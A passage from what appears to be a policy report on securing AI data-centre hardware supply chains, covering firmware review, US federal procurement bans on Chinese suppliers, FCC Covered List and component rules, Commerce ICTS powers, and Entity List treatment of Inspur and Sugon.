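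Buyers can avoid part of the problem by building the firmware themselves. If a developer compiles the management controller's firmware from source code it has read, using its own compiler, and signs the result, it doesn't need to compare its binary with anyone else's. Where that isn't possible, it should ask for repeatable builds in the contract, starting with the management controller and the traffic card. It should also ask for one firmware version for all customers. In 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station because the software differed between phone companies.

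Matching binaries does not verify the chips that run them. When Huawei began replacing American parts, the HCSEC Oversight Board expected that the centre would have to do much more hardware work to reach the same level of confidence. A server maker that swaps a chip because of a shortage or a trade dispute creates the same problem, so the contract should require notice of any such change before delivery.

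Inspectors also need to decide whom to tell about a flaw. The British centre normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. China's reporting rule would now require Huawei to pass such a report to the Chinese government within 48 hours. An AI developer that finds a serious flaw in firmware written in Shenzhen should protect its own servers before it tells the vendor, as Britain did in 2019.

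## Screening purchases under US federal procurement bans

The US government refuses to buy some companies' products and sometimes refuses to deal with contractors that use them, so a buyer can lose government business by using a vendor's equipment even if it trusts the vendor. These bans apply through government contracts, unlike the FCC's Covered List, which applies to the whole US market. A cloud company has to follow them if it sells to a federal agency, but mostly doesn't if it has no government customers.

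### Section 889 and its five companies

Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act is the model for most later rules. Its standard contract clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021). The clause covers five Chinese companies and their subsidiaries and affiliates. For Huawei and ZTE, it covers all telecoms equipment. For the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, it covers telecoms and video surveillance equipment, but only for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure and other national security purposes. The Secretary of Defense can add companies that he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or has other ties to.

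Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying anything that uses this equipment as a "substantial or essential component" of any system. The clause defines that as any component necessary for the proper function or performance of equipment, a system or a service, so even a $3 part counts if the machine needs it. Part A also bars the equipment as "critical technology", which mostly means items on US lists of arms, nuclear goods and export-controlled products.

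Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses the equipment in the same way, even if only for private customers. A federal contractor's frontier cluster therefore has to comply even if no agency ever uses it.

Part B doesn't apply to the contractor's suppliers, because the contractor doesn't have to include it in subcontracts, though it must include the rest of the clause. A factory that builds the contractor's servers can therefore run its network on Huawei switches. That network may carry the firmware that workers load onto the servers, so it could matter more to the buyer than a camera in the buyer's own car park.

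There are two exceptions. Contractors may provide services that connect to someone else's facilities, such as roaming on a foreign phone network. They may also provide telecoms equipment that can't route or redirect users' traffic or see any of their data. This might include a simple signal booster.

Waivers are now rare. Agency heads could once grant temporary ones, but the last of these expired in August 2022. Only the Director of National Intelligence can still grant a waiver.

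### A camera and a network card

Suppose a cloud company rents servers to NASA and the Defense Department, and runs an AI data center in Ohio that no agency uses. On Monday 1 March 2027, a technician in Ohio replaces a loading-dock camera and finds that Hikvision made it, although the case has another brand's name. The same day, a check shows that one type of network card contains a chip from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

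The company first needs to know where else it has the same camera and card. The clause requires only a "reasonable inquiry" into information the company already has, not an audit. Purchase records may satisfy this requirement, but they will list the camera under the wrong brand. The company would do better to search its network as well, because the first half of a device's hardware address usually identifies the registered maker.

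The decision about the camera is easier. The surveillance system can't work properly without it, and a large data center is plausibly critical infrastructure. The company would risk its federal business if it kept a cheap camera on the argument that a private loading dock has nothing to do with national security. The exception for equipment that can't see users' data doesn't apply, because it covers only telecoms equipment. The company should remove the camera and any others like it.

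The network card is harder to judge because the clause doesn't define "telecommunications equipment". The card's chip may be covered, because the clause bans products that use covered equipment as a component and this chip handles network traffic, although the company could argue that a chip is only a part and that an unlisted company made the card. If the chip is covered, the exception won't apply, because the chip has access to the data passing through it. The company should ask its lawyers and the agencies' contracting officers, and take the cards out of sensitive servers while it waits for answers.

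The law is therefore clearer about the camera than about the card, although an attacker could more easily steal a model through the card. A company that looks only at its legal duties could make the mistake of dealing with the camera first.

The company has one business day to report covered equipment, so its first report is due on Tuesday 2 March. The clause isn't limited to equipment the company supplies to the government, so reporting the Ohio camera too is safer. The report gives the contract and order numbers, the supplier, brand and model, a description of the item, and any steps taken to reduce the risk. It goes to NASA's contracting officer and to a Defense Department website. By 16 March, ten business days later, the company must explain what it did to keep such equipment out and what it will change. The company should report the card in the same way unless it is confident that the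 chip isn't covered.

While the company is still using the camera, no agency may sign or renew a contract with it, but the company's existing contracts don't automatically end. When the company next bids, it must declare whether it uses covered equipment. Under the Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026), a set of interim purchasing rules, contracting officers may rely on a "does not" answer unless they have an independent reason to doubt it. If the company says it does use the equipment, the officers can't award the contract without a waiver.

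The company should also check the wording of each contract, because clause numbers and deadlines may differ as agencies move to a rewritten version of the federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon adopted the new version on 1 February 2026.

### The rules built on the same pattern

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it bars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Part A | All agencies | Buying products that use the five companies' equipment | In force since August 2019 |
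| Section 889, Part B | All agencies | Contracts with companies that use that equipment | In force since August 2020 |
| Section 5949 | All agencies | Buying electronics with chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT | Takes effect 23 December 2027; rule proposed February 2026 |
| Section 1260H, direct ban | Defense Department | Contracts with listed Chinese companies | In force since 30 June 2026 |
| Section 1260H, indirect ban | Defense Department | Buying listed companies' products through others | Takes effect 30 June 2027 |
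| Federal exclusion orders | The agencies that each order covers | Any company or product an order names | Contract rules since December 2023; first public order in September 2025 |

### Section 5949 and Chinese chips

Section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation act reaches further into a server than Section 889. The FAR Council's proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), covers chips that SMIC, CXMT or YMTC designs, produces or provides. CXMT makes working memory, and YMTC makes the flash memory in solid-state drives. SMIC makes chips to other companies' designs, so an American company's power-control chip would count if SMIC made it.

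For critical systems, which are mainly military and intelligence systems, the rule also bars a product with no banned chips if it uses another device that contains them. The FAR Council, which writes the federal purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone that contains a banned chip.

The rule also appears to cover cloud services, because it applies to "electronic services", meaning any service that uses electronic products. But contractors could keep equipment they acquired before 23 December 2027 and continue to use banned chips as spare parts for it. A cluster bought in November 2027 with CXMT memory could therefore serve federal customers for years. Commercial products with no alternative source would get another year. After that, an agency could grant renewable two-year waivers if it couldn't find a compliant product at an acceptable price and the waiver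 wouldn't compromise critical security interests.

The proposal has no equivalent of Part B, so a contractor could still use these chips in clusters that do no federal work. Contractors would have to certify that they had made a reasonable inquiry, and report within 72 hours any banned chip they found later. The FAR Council considered asking for a hardware bill of materials as proof, but decided against it because of the cost and how few companies use one.

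### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The list was at first only a "name and shame" tool (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026), but Congress later attached purchasing bans to it. The June 2026 update added 65 entities, including Alibaba, Baidu and the car and battery maker BYD, and removed ten (Holland & Knight, 2026).

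The list can also change without explanation. In February the Pentagon posted a version without YMTC and CXMT, then withdrew it within hours (DLA Piper, 2026). The June list includes both, according to Trivium China's *Pentagon finally updates 1260H list* (2026). A buyer who relied on the February version to approve either company as a memory supplier would have had to reverse the decision four months later.

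The direct ban stops the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies or companies they control. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) points out that the ban may not change much at first because of the kinds of companies on the list. The Pentagon also exempted contracts it signed before 30 June 2026, even if it later extends them. But its definition of a Chinese military company is wider than the 1260H list and includes Chinese companies on the Entity List, which otherwise limits only exports to them.

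The indirect ban should matter more to server buyers, but its scope is less certain. According to the National Law Review, it covers listed companies' finished products but exempts components inside an unlisted company's product. ExecutiveGov describes it as covering goods "incorporating" listed companies' products, which sounds much wider. The Pentagon's July rules left the paragraph for this ban blank. If the component exemption applies, this ban would not stop the Pentagon from buying a Dell server with CXMT memory, but Section 5949 would normally prohibit the purchase starting in December 2027.

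Contractors can ask for more time if they have a compelling reason and a plan to phase out the listed companies' products. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, said many firms deal with companies tied to the list "either knowingly or unknowingly," according to Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026). He also said waiting until 2027 to request a waiver would be painful.

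Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. On 26 October a judge temporarily blocked a related rule that barred companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba from Pentagon contracts, but Alibaba remains on the list, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The injunction doesn't make it easier for the Pentagon to buy Alibaba's products.

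### Exclusion orders

A 2018 law lets the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence exclude a company or product from federal purchases, or order agencies to remove it from their systems. They can act against a new threat without waiting for Congress to name another company. Contractors have to check a government website for new orders. The first public order, against the Swiss backup-software company Acronis, applied to intelligence systems, not to federal purchasing generally.

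The Pentagon has a separate power to exclude a supplier from military and intelligence systems. Officials must first assess the risk, decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. They may keep their reasons secret, in which case the supplier can't challenge the decision through a bid protest. Because of this secrecy, a private AI developer could unknowingly keep buying from a supplier the Pentagon has rejected.

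### Do contractors comply?

Officials estimated in 2020 that Part B would cost about $12 billion in its first year and more than $2 billion a year after that. The FAR Council expects Section 5949 to cost much less, at $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years. It does not estimate how much the rule would reduce tampering risk.

The Section 5949 estimate looks low. It is based on each main contractor spending 12 hours a year tracing its chips and each subcontractor spending four. That may be enough for a company reselling printers, but a company selling GPU servers has far more parts to trace. The FAR Council also estimates that 2,295 companies will have banned chips to disclose. That is 5% of the main contractors alone, although the Council describes it as 5% of contractors and subcontractors together. Applying 5% to both groups gives 13,770 companies, six times as many.

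Audits give some reason to doubt contractors' declarations. The General Services Administration runs large purchasing catalogues for other agencies, and in 2023 its inspector general found that contractors were still offering prohibited telecoms equipment in them. The agency had relied on contractors' own statements and an automated search that missed some items.

Relabelling makes such mistakes easy. In 2021 TechCrunch and the surveillance trade publication IPVM reported that federal agencies, including the Army, had bought equipment from Lorex, a brand that Dahua then owned. A buyer searching only for the name "Dahua" would have missed the link. In 2019 prosecutors also charged Aventura, a New York company, with passing off Chinese-made security equipment as American in sales to the military. Investigators had a lead because an airman noticed Chinese characters on a body camera's screen,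 a clue that a network card, which has no screen, could not provide.

Aventura was a fraud case, and enforcement cases based on Section 889 alone are hard to find. That could mean most contractors comply or few get caught. A false declaration can lead to heavy damages under the False Claims Act, which gives honest companies a reason to check what they buy. The threat of damages does less to stop a supplier that lies to the contractor, because the contractor may then make a false declaration in good faith.

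### Who and what the rules miss

An AI company with no federal contracts can legally ignore all these procurement bans. In many cases a contractor's sister company can too, because Part B applies to the entity that signs the contract. A corporate group could put its federal work in one subsidiary and its frontier cluster in another. A developer without federal contracts may still benefit from the bans if it rents servers from a cloud company that has federal contracts. The proposed chip rule would also require some contractors to tell their private customers about banned chips in their products.

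Rules that name companies also miss unlisted companies that pose similar risks. A new firmware company in Shenzhen may be as exposed to Chinese officials as Hikvision, but Section 889 wouldn't cover it unless it were an affiliate of a named company or the Secretary of Defense added it. These rules generally don't exclude Taiwanese server makers' factories in mainland China either.

The bans reduce tampering risk only where a buyer would otherwise have used a named company's equipment. Banning Huawei switches from an American developer's cluster adds no protection if the developer was never going to install them. Section 889 is more likely to affect the developer's choice of cameras and radios, and Section 5949 its choice of memory, drives and small control chips. A developer can start with the government's lists, but it should add any supplier that fails its own test for code-bearing parts.

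## Applying bans that cover the whole US market

An AI developer with no government customers can ignore the procurement bans, but not a ban that covers the whole US market. Two federal agencies can impose such a ban. The FCC can withhold the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them, and the Commerce Department can forbid dealings in technology from suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The FCC expanded its bans repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, while the Commerce Department shelved a measure aimed at data centers.

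### How a security finding becomes an import ban

The FCC can't add equipment to the Covered List on its own initiative. Congress or one of the national security bodies named in law must first decide that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. For the newest entries, a group of agencies wrote a "national security determination" and sent it to the FCC. The FCC must then update the list, according to Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List*. It usually does so on the next business day, without re-examining the threat.

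The Covered List works as an import ban because the FCC regulates radio interference. Fast digital circuits give off weak radio waves even in a device with no antenna, so most electronics need an FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list can't get one.

Suppliers obtain authorisation in two ways. For a product with a radio transmitter, such as a phone, they normally apply to a private certification body and submit photographs of the circuits. For an ordinary computer, they can usually do their own testing and declare that the product complies. Most equipment in a server hall has no radio, so suppliers can generally use the declaration without anyone outside the company inspecting the hardware. In July 2026 the FCC proposed a register of products authorised by declaration.

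An FCC authorisation covers a model, so the supplier can import identical units for years. A ban on new authorisations therefore leaves already authorised models on sale unless the FCC acts against those too.

### Huawei's new models, then its old ones

The 2022 ban on new models covers all telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the ban depends on how the product is used, as it does in Section 889. A Hikvision camera guarding a power station is covered, while one in a corner shop isn't. But the FCC won't approve any new Hikvision camera until the full Commission accepts the company's plan for keeping its products out of the banned uses.

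Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 rules in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure, calling it "unjustifiably broad". The definition had included things merely connected to critical infrastructure. The FCC adopted a new one in July 2026. Its fact sheet on the draft describes a narrower definition, taken from the USA PATRIOT Act, which covers systems so vital that losing them would badly harm security, the economy or public health. A large data center that banks and hospitals depend on could well qualify, but it is less clear whether a cluster used only to train models would.

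In October 2025 the FCC also decided to stop authorising devices that contain a modular transmitter (a ready-made radio unit) on the Covered List. Servers rarely need a radio, so this rule is more likely to affect a data center's wireless sensors and door locks.

The same vote created a process for banning models that the FCC had already approved. Until then, Huawei's older models could still enter the country (FCC, 2025). The FCC first used the process against companies listed before 2025. *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported the decision in late June, and the ban took effect on 16 July (*US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones*, 2026). Nobody may now import or sell the banned models, but owners may keep using them.

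### Bans by place, and the exemptions

On 22 December 2025, the FCC listed foreign-made drones and their critical parts, regardless of the manufacturer. It added consumer routers on 23 March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. All four entries apply to every foreign country.

According to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List To Include Foreign-Produced Routers*, a router counts as foreign if even one major stage of its production happens abroad. Hardly any AI server would count as domestic under that test. A rack that Foxconn assembled in Houston from American-designed chips would still be foreign if its boards were soldered in Taiwan. The Covered List has no entry for servers, but if the FCC added one with the same test, whoever granted exemptions would decide which AI servers reached the market.

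The exemptions are called conditional approvals. A company applies to the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, or, for most categories, to the Department of Homeland Security. It must disclose its owners, its suppliers and its plan to move production to the United States. An approval can cover one model or a company's whole range.

Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies had received conditional approvals by November 2026, and that the average review had fallen from 40 days to 24. The FCC claims that the companies promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs, or about $62 million and 66 jobs each. A 24-day review may be long enough to study a company's owners and suppliers, but it is very unlikely to include a search of its firmware. Even with Huawei's source code, the 39 staff of the British Huawei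 centre examined only 42 products in a year. For a buyer, a conditional approval is evidence that officials trust the company and like its investment plan, but not that anyone has checked the product for tampering.

The router entry applies to very little of the equipment in a frontier cluster, because it excludes equipment intended exclusively for industrial, enterprise or military use, according to *FCC Revises Guidance On Consumer-Grade Routers Added To Covered List*. It would cover a home router that an engineer plugs in to reach the building controls from a laptop, if the router were a new model.

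### Letting banned products receive updates

The FCC's October 2025 rules could have stopped owners of foreign drones and routers from getting security fixes. The rules prohibited changes to approved equipment once it was on the Covered List, and a firmware update can count as a change. The agency had to waive this prohibition each time it listed a new category. The waivers for drones and routers now last until 2029, and the FCC has proposed making such waivers permanent.

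The waivers for software updates are sensible, because Volt Typhoon got into old routers through flaws that the makers had stopped fixing. But a disloyal vendor or a hacker could still use those updates to tamper with equipment, so a cluster's owner should test each one before installing it.

Shortages also forced the FCC to allow some hardware changes. Since May 2026 it has let several companies, including AT&T, swap parts in routers it had already approved. In October it allowed Intel to alter the robotic vehicles in its factories for a year, but kept the nature of the changes confidential, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Buyers need to know about each swap because the new part was not in the product when the FCC approved it.

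### Huawei chips inside other companies' products

Until October 2026, a company that was not on the FCC's Covered List could generally build a Huawei chip into its own product and sell it in the United States. The FCC closed this gap with a component rule, adopted in July and in force since 13 October. It now refuses to authorise a device containing a logic-bearing component from a company named on the list if it would refuse the same device made by that company.

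The definition of "logic-bearing" is broad, covering any physical part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles a second, a threshold that a quartz watch exceeds. A plain battery cell is exempt, but the electronics that manage the battery probably aren't. The FCC names management controllers as parts that need logic. A bare circuit board generates no timing signals, so it probably falls outside the definition until someone solders chips to it.

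CTIA, which represents wireless companies, wanted the rule to cover only parts that can redirect users' traffic or see their data. The FCC refused, partly because a compromised chip could disrupt a network by causing power spikes, without reading any data. That reasoning also applies to a frontier cluster, which a saboteur may be able to disrupt without access to the model.

Under the rule's second condition, a finished product is barred only if it is of a kind that the listed company couldn't get approved. Huawei's entry covers telecoms and video surveillance equipment, so a new network switch with a Huawei chip is barred, but a coolant pump with the same chip probably isn't. An AI server is harder to classify. Its network cards clearly carry communications, but its main job is calculation, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the whole machine is telecoms equipment.

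The FCC also turned down several requests to go further. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, suggested covering components from any company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, which would have included every chipmaker in China. The FCC found too little support for this proposal in the comments it received, and device makers had warned that they could not trace so many parts. Chris McGuire asked the FCC to list SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, the three chipmakers in Section 5949, but it has no authority to do that without a determination from someone else.

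The adopted rule also leaves out software and firmware for now, although *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) describes the FCC's emerging framework as reaching both. This is a large omission for AI servers, because the component rule wouldn't apply if a Huawei team wrote the firmware for a management controller that another company manufactured.

### The first refusals

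On 22 October, nine days after the rule took effect, the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained the Hi3516CV610, a video chip from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the products "potential spyware", according to The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip*. The agency noted that HiSilicon advertised the chip for surveillance and face detection. Those are ordinary functions for a security camera chip, and the FCC published no evidence that anyone had tampered with the Hi3516CV610.

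Infobae's *Estados Unidos bloqueó por primera vez dos aparatos por llevar un chip* (2026) points out that the FCC named neither manufacturer and didn't explain how it found the chips. Applicants have to submit internal photographs and certify that the product contains no banned parts, so someone may have just read the label on the chip. Such a check would offer little protection against a supplier who ground off the label, and none for a server that never went to a certification body.

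Honest manufacturers have trouble too, because no complete list of banned component makers exists. The Covered List includes the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, but those companies don't yet have to declare every subsidiary that makes parts. The list of subsidiaries that Huawei filed in 2023 left out HiSilicon, one of the best-known chip designers in China. A server company that checked parts only against that filing would have approved the HiSilicon chips that led to the first refusals.

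The FCC may require bills of materials covering both hardware and software. If buyers could see them, these lists would help them find a HiSilicon chip on a network card without taking the card apart. They would do little for servers if the requirement applied only to products that go through certification, so the proposed register of self-declared products may matter just as much. The FCC has also asked whether to refuse, or normally refuse, any device with hardware, software or firmware from a listed company.

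### What the FCC's rules reach in a cluster

| Equipment a cluster's owner might buy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Huawei or ZTE switch | Barred since 2022 |
| Older Huawei switch that the FCC once approved | Import and sale barred since July 2026 if the June ban covers the model; use allowed |
| New switch from an unlisted company, with a HiSilicon chip | Barred since 13 October 2026 |
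| The same switch, approved before 13 October | Allowed, if the maker doesn't make a change that brings it under a ban |
| AI server with a HiSilicon chip on its management module | Unclear; depends on whether the server is telecoms equipment |
| AI server with CXMT memory | Allowed unless CXMT joins the Covered List |
| AI server that Foxconn assembled in Shenzhen | Allowed |
| Enterprise router made in Taiwan or China by an unlisted company | Allowed |

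The exception for older approvals could last for years. A company that obtained approval in September 2026 for a switch with a HiSilicon chip could sell the identical switch to a cluster operator in 2028, unless the FCC used its newer power to ban old models. A buyer should therefore ask what components a switch contains, even if its authorisation is valid.

American developers were already unlikely to buy Huawei switches, so the component rule is the FCC measure most likely to remove a suspect part from their clusters. But it blocks only the vendor route, and only for listed companies.

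### Commerce's wider power

The Commerce Department's ICTS rules could reach much more of an AI server. In May 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which lets the department block future deals involving risky information technology. The order relies on an emergency-powers law and covers importing, buying, installing and using a product.

The order sets a two-part test, which Sherman describes. First, someone whom a foreign adversary owns, controls, or has under its jurisdiction or direction must have designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. Second, the deal must create at least one of three risks:

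- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy
- an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

In January 2021 the department named six foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. It can act against one company or a whole class of technology, so it could ban management controllers with firmware written by engineers in China, whatever the server's brand. The FCC can't do that with its current Covered List entries, which don't include Taiwanese server makers with teams in Shenzhen. Buyers need to know whether Chinese officials can compel the people who control the firmware, and the ICTS test comes much closer to addressing that.

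By early February 2026, however, the department had used this power only twice. In June 2024 it banned sales of Kaspersky's software. In January 2025 it issued a rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars with internet or similar links. From the 2027 model year, the rule bars sales of cars from makers tied to China or Russia, and of cars that use such companies' software. From the 2030 model year, it also bans those companies' connectivity hardware.

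A rule for data centers could copy that timetable. A server maker could probably replace a suspect team's firmware within a year or two, but would need longer to redesign a board around a different chip. Replacing the firmware first would also stop that team from sending new code to equipment already in use.

### The data center measure that Commerce shelved

The department had been working on restrictions on Chinese data center equipment but put them on hold. Alper (2026) reported this in February in *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit*, citing unnamed officials and others familiar with the plans. The department also shelved proposed bans on Chinese electric trucks and buses, on home routers from TP-Link, and on some business of China's state telecoms companies.

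Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in October 2025, when China promised to delay restrictions on exports of rare-earth minerals. Commerce Department leaders then told the staff responsible for foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia", two of Alper's sources said. That instruction is hard to defend on security grounds, because neither country supplies many parts for AI servers. Progress had been slow even before the truce. Two people said that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge, had delayed the measures while he sought support from the White House and the commerce secretary.

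In January the administration pushed out two senior officials in the ICTS office, including its head. Katelyn Christ, a political appointee with experience in the office, was due to take over. One source thought she might revive some measures if relations with China worsened.

The office still runs a trusted-supplier programme for connected vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Tip Of The Spear*. But it was the FCC that was working on the new data center proposal Reuters reported in August, a draft ban on new Chinese optical transceivers.

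### One product, two agencies

The two tools can lead to different outcomes, as they did for drones. The Commerce Department asked for public comments on drone risks in January 2025 and sent a draft rule to the White House on 8 October. At a meeting on 11 December, DJI, the Chinese company that sells more than half of America's commercial drones, told officials that blanket restrictions would be unnecessary and "conceptually flawed". The department withdrew the draft on 8 January 2026, according to PetaPixel's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Proposed Restrictions on Chinese-Made Drones* (2026). The FCC had listed foreign drones on 22 December 2025, and its ban stayed in force.

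The FCC's action might have made the Commerce rule seem unnecessary, although the FCC's ban didn't stop sales of drones it had already approved, which an ICTS rule could have covered. The timing, three months before Trump planned to visit Beijing, also suggests that diplomacy played a part.

| | FCC's Covered List | Commerce's ICTS rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Import and sale of devices that need FCC approval; not use | Import, sale, installation and use, including software and services |
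| Suppliers covered | Named companies, or everyone making a product in certain places | Anyone a listed adversary owns, controls, or has under its jurisdiction or direction |
| Evidence required | Another body's finding of unacceptable risk, which the FCC doesn't re-examine | An adversary link, and a finding of undue or unacceptable risk |
| Speed | Usually a day after the finding | Two uses in almost seven years |
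| Exposure to diplomacy | The White House can hold back a finding | The department can shelve a draft, and has done so |

Neither tool requires proof that a supplier has tampered with anything. In their use of evidence, they differ mostly in who makes the finding and how easily a company can dispute it. The FCC has argued in court that companies must ask the full Commission to review a listing before they go to a judge. *Tip Of The Spear* gives this resistance to legal challenge as one reason officials favour the Covered List. It also means that a wrongly listed company waits longer for an independent hearing.

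The FCC's traditional independence from the president now protects it less from diplomatic pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which expanded his power over such agencies, as The Indian Express' *Trump administration drafts curbs on new Chinese data center components* points out. The determinations also come from his administration, so the White House can avoid offending Beijing by not sending one. A worldwide location rule may be easier to defend to Chinese diplomats because it doesn't name China, but that also makes it less targeted against tampering.

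### The administration's case, and its critics

The FCC justifies its component rule by pointing out that ordinary buyers can't inspect the chips in what they buy. It would rather make manufacturers pay a "one-time compliance cost" than leave customers with the risk. The point about ordinary buyers is good, although a hyperscaler with its own hardware engineers is much better able to inspect what it buys. But the cost won't be one-time, because manufacturers change chips whenever a part runs short or a cheaper one appears, so they will have to keep checking for as long as they sell the product.

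Manufacturers object mainly to the rule's breadth. The Information Technology Industry Council called categories such as "logic-bearing hardware" unworkable, and the navigation company Garmin wanted a list of specific parts. The FCC answered with its 9,000-cycle definition, which is clear but includes nearly every chip. The harder problem for an honest company is finding out which suppliers belong to Huawei, so complete lists of subsidiaries would help more than a narrower definition.

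The technology site The Verge asked whether the bans make people safer or merely let the agency make "a show of enforcement". Two blocked video products aren't enough evidence to answer that. The number of designs manufacturers changed before applying would be a better measure, but nobody has published it.

The Commerce Department says it is actively using its ICTS powers against foreign technology. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Alper that the pause made sense for an administration seeking stability, because China could restrict rare-earth exports again. That risk is worth weighing, since a cutoff could stop production of equipment that a cluster needs.

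Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, considered the pause self-defeating. He said the United States was trying to escape China's hold over rare earths while letting it gain new leverage in data centers. Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". No public evidence shows that China controls any American data center. The warning is more persuasive as an argument about timing, because the executive order applies only to future deals. If the department issues a rule in 2028, the order gives it no mandate to review servers that developers bought in 2026.

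Sherman objects more broadly that the FCC was repealing some cybersecurity rules for telecoms companies while it was adding companies and whole categories of foreign-made equipment to its list. At the same time, the government was cutting staff at the agencies that help defend American networks. A ban on Huawei chips does not protect a carrier or data center whose approved equipment still has a default password.

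## Deciding about Chinese server makers: Inspur, Sugon and Lenovo

A cluster's owner may be offered servers from three large Chinese makers, and the US government treats them differently. Sugon and much of the Inspur group are on the Entity List. Lenovo isn't, and federal agencies buy its computers. The list doesn't show that Sugon and Inspur are forbidden or that Lenovo is approved.

### What the Entity List forbids

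The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Anyone sending a listed company goods that US export rules control needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the list. But according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that entity", and BIS has no authority over imports. An AI developer with no government contracts could therefore legally buy an Inspur server, unless another rule prohibited it. For Pentagon contracts, however, the direct ban extends to Chinese companies on the list.

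A listing still complicates a purchase. BIS treats any deal with a listed company as a red flag and tells buyers to check that American parts reached the company legally, which would be hard to show for a recent Inspur server with NVIDIA chips. Sending a faulty tray back to a listed maker for repair is itself an export, so it may need a licence that BIS would probably refuse. A maker that loses access to American chips also has to substitute others, as Huawei did, so the next delivery may differ from the servers the buyer inspected.

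A listing is also weak evidence about the servers themselves, because the committee that decides on listings doesn't have to find anything wrong with a company's products. The committee, made up of officials from several departments, can add a company by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote.

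A listing normally covers the named company and its branches, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which would also restrict foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November as part of the trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule would not cover American companies owned by listed ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

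### Sugon

BIS added Sugon to the Entity List in June 2019. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) describes it as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale supercomputers, which do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged the main fact behind the listing, that its machines had military users and uses, though Beijing objected to the decision. BIS also listed Higon, which Sugon majority-owned, and two of Higon's chip affiliates. BIS didn't accuse Sugon of tampering with a customer's servers.

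Former Sugon executives founded another server maker, Nettrix, within about a year of Sugon's listing. BIS listed Nettrix only in March 2025, along with three other companies that had given Sugon "significant manufacturing capabilities", according to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). For about five years, a buyer who screened suppliers by name would have rejected Sugon but accepted Nettrix.

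American and European developers lose almost nothing by excluding Inspur and Sugon, which few of them would consider anyway. Both companies have their engineers and factories in China, so they fail any test based on whom Chinese officials can compel.

### Inspur and Aivres

Inspur is harder to recognise because one of its subsidiaries trades as IEIT Systems. BIS listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023 for getting or trying to get American goods that would help modernise China's military, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Blacklists Chinese Tech Firms Loongson and Inspur*. The order didn't cover a subsidiary that Intel and others had been selling to. In March 2025 BIS added six subsidiaries, including IEIT Systems, for helping Inspur develop military supercomputers.

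One of the six was Inspur Taiwan, so a buyer who trusted every supplier with a Taiwanese address would have trusted a unit of China's Inspur. Taiwan's economics minister said the government would investigate why the company had been listed, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan to probe local unit of China's Inspur added to U.S. blacklist* (2025).

Inspur is the largest server maker in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The research firm IDC ranked it first in the world for AI servers in the first half of 2021, with about 20% of the market. IEIT's 3.3% share of server revenue in early 2026 covers all servers, so we can't compare the two figures to measure how much of the AI server market Inspur has lost.

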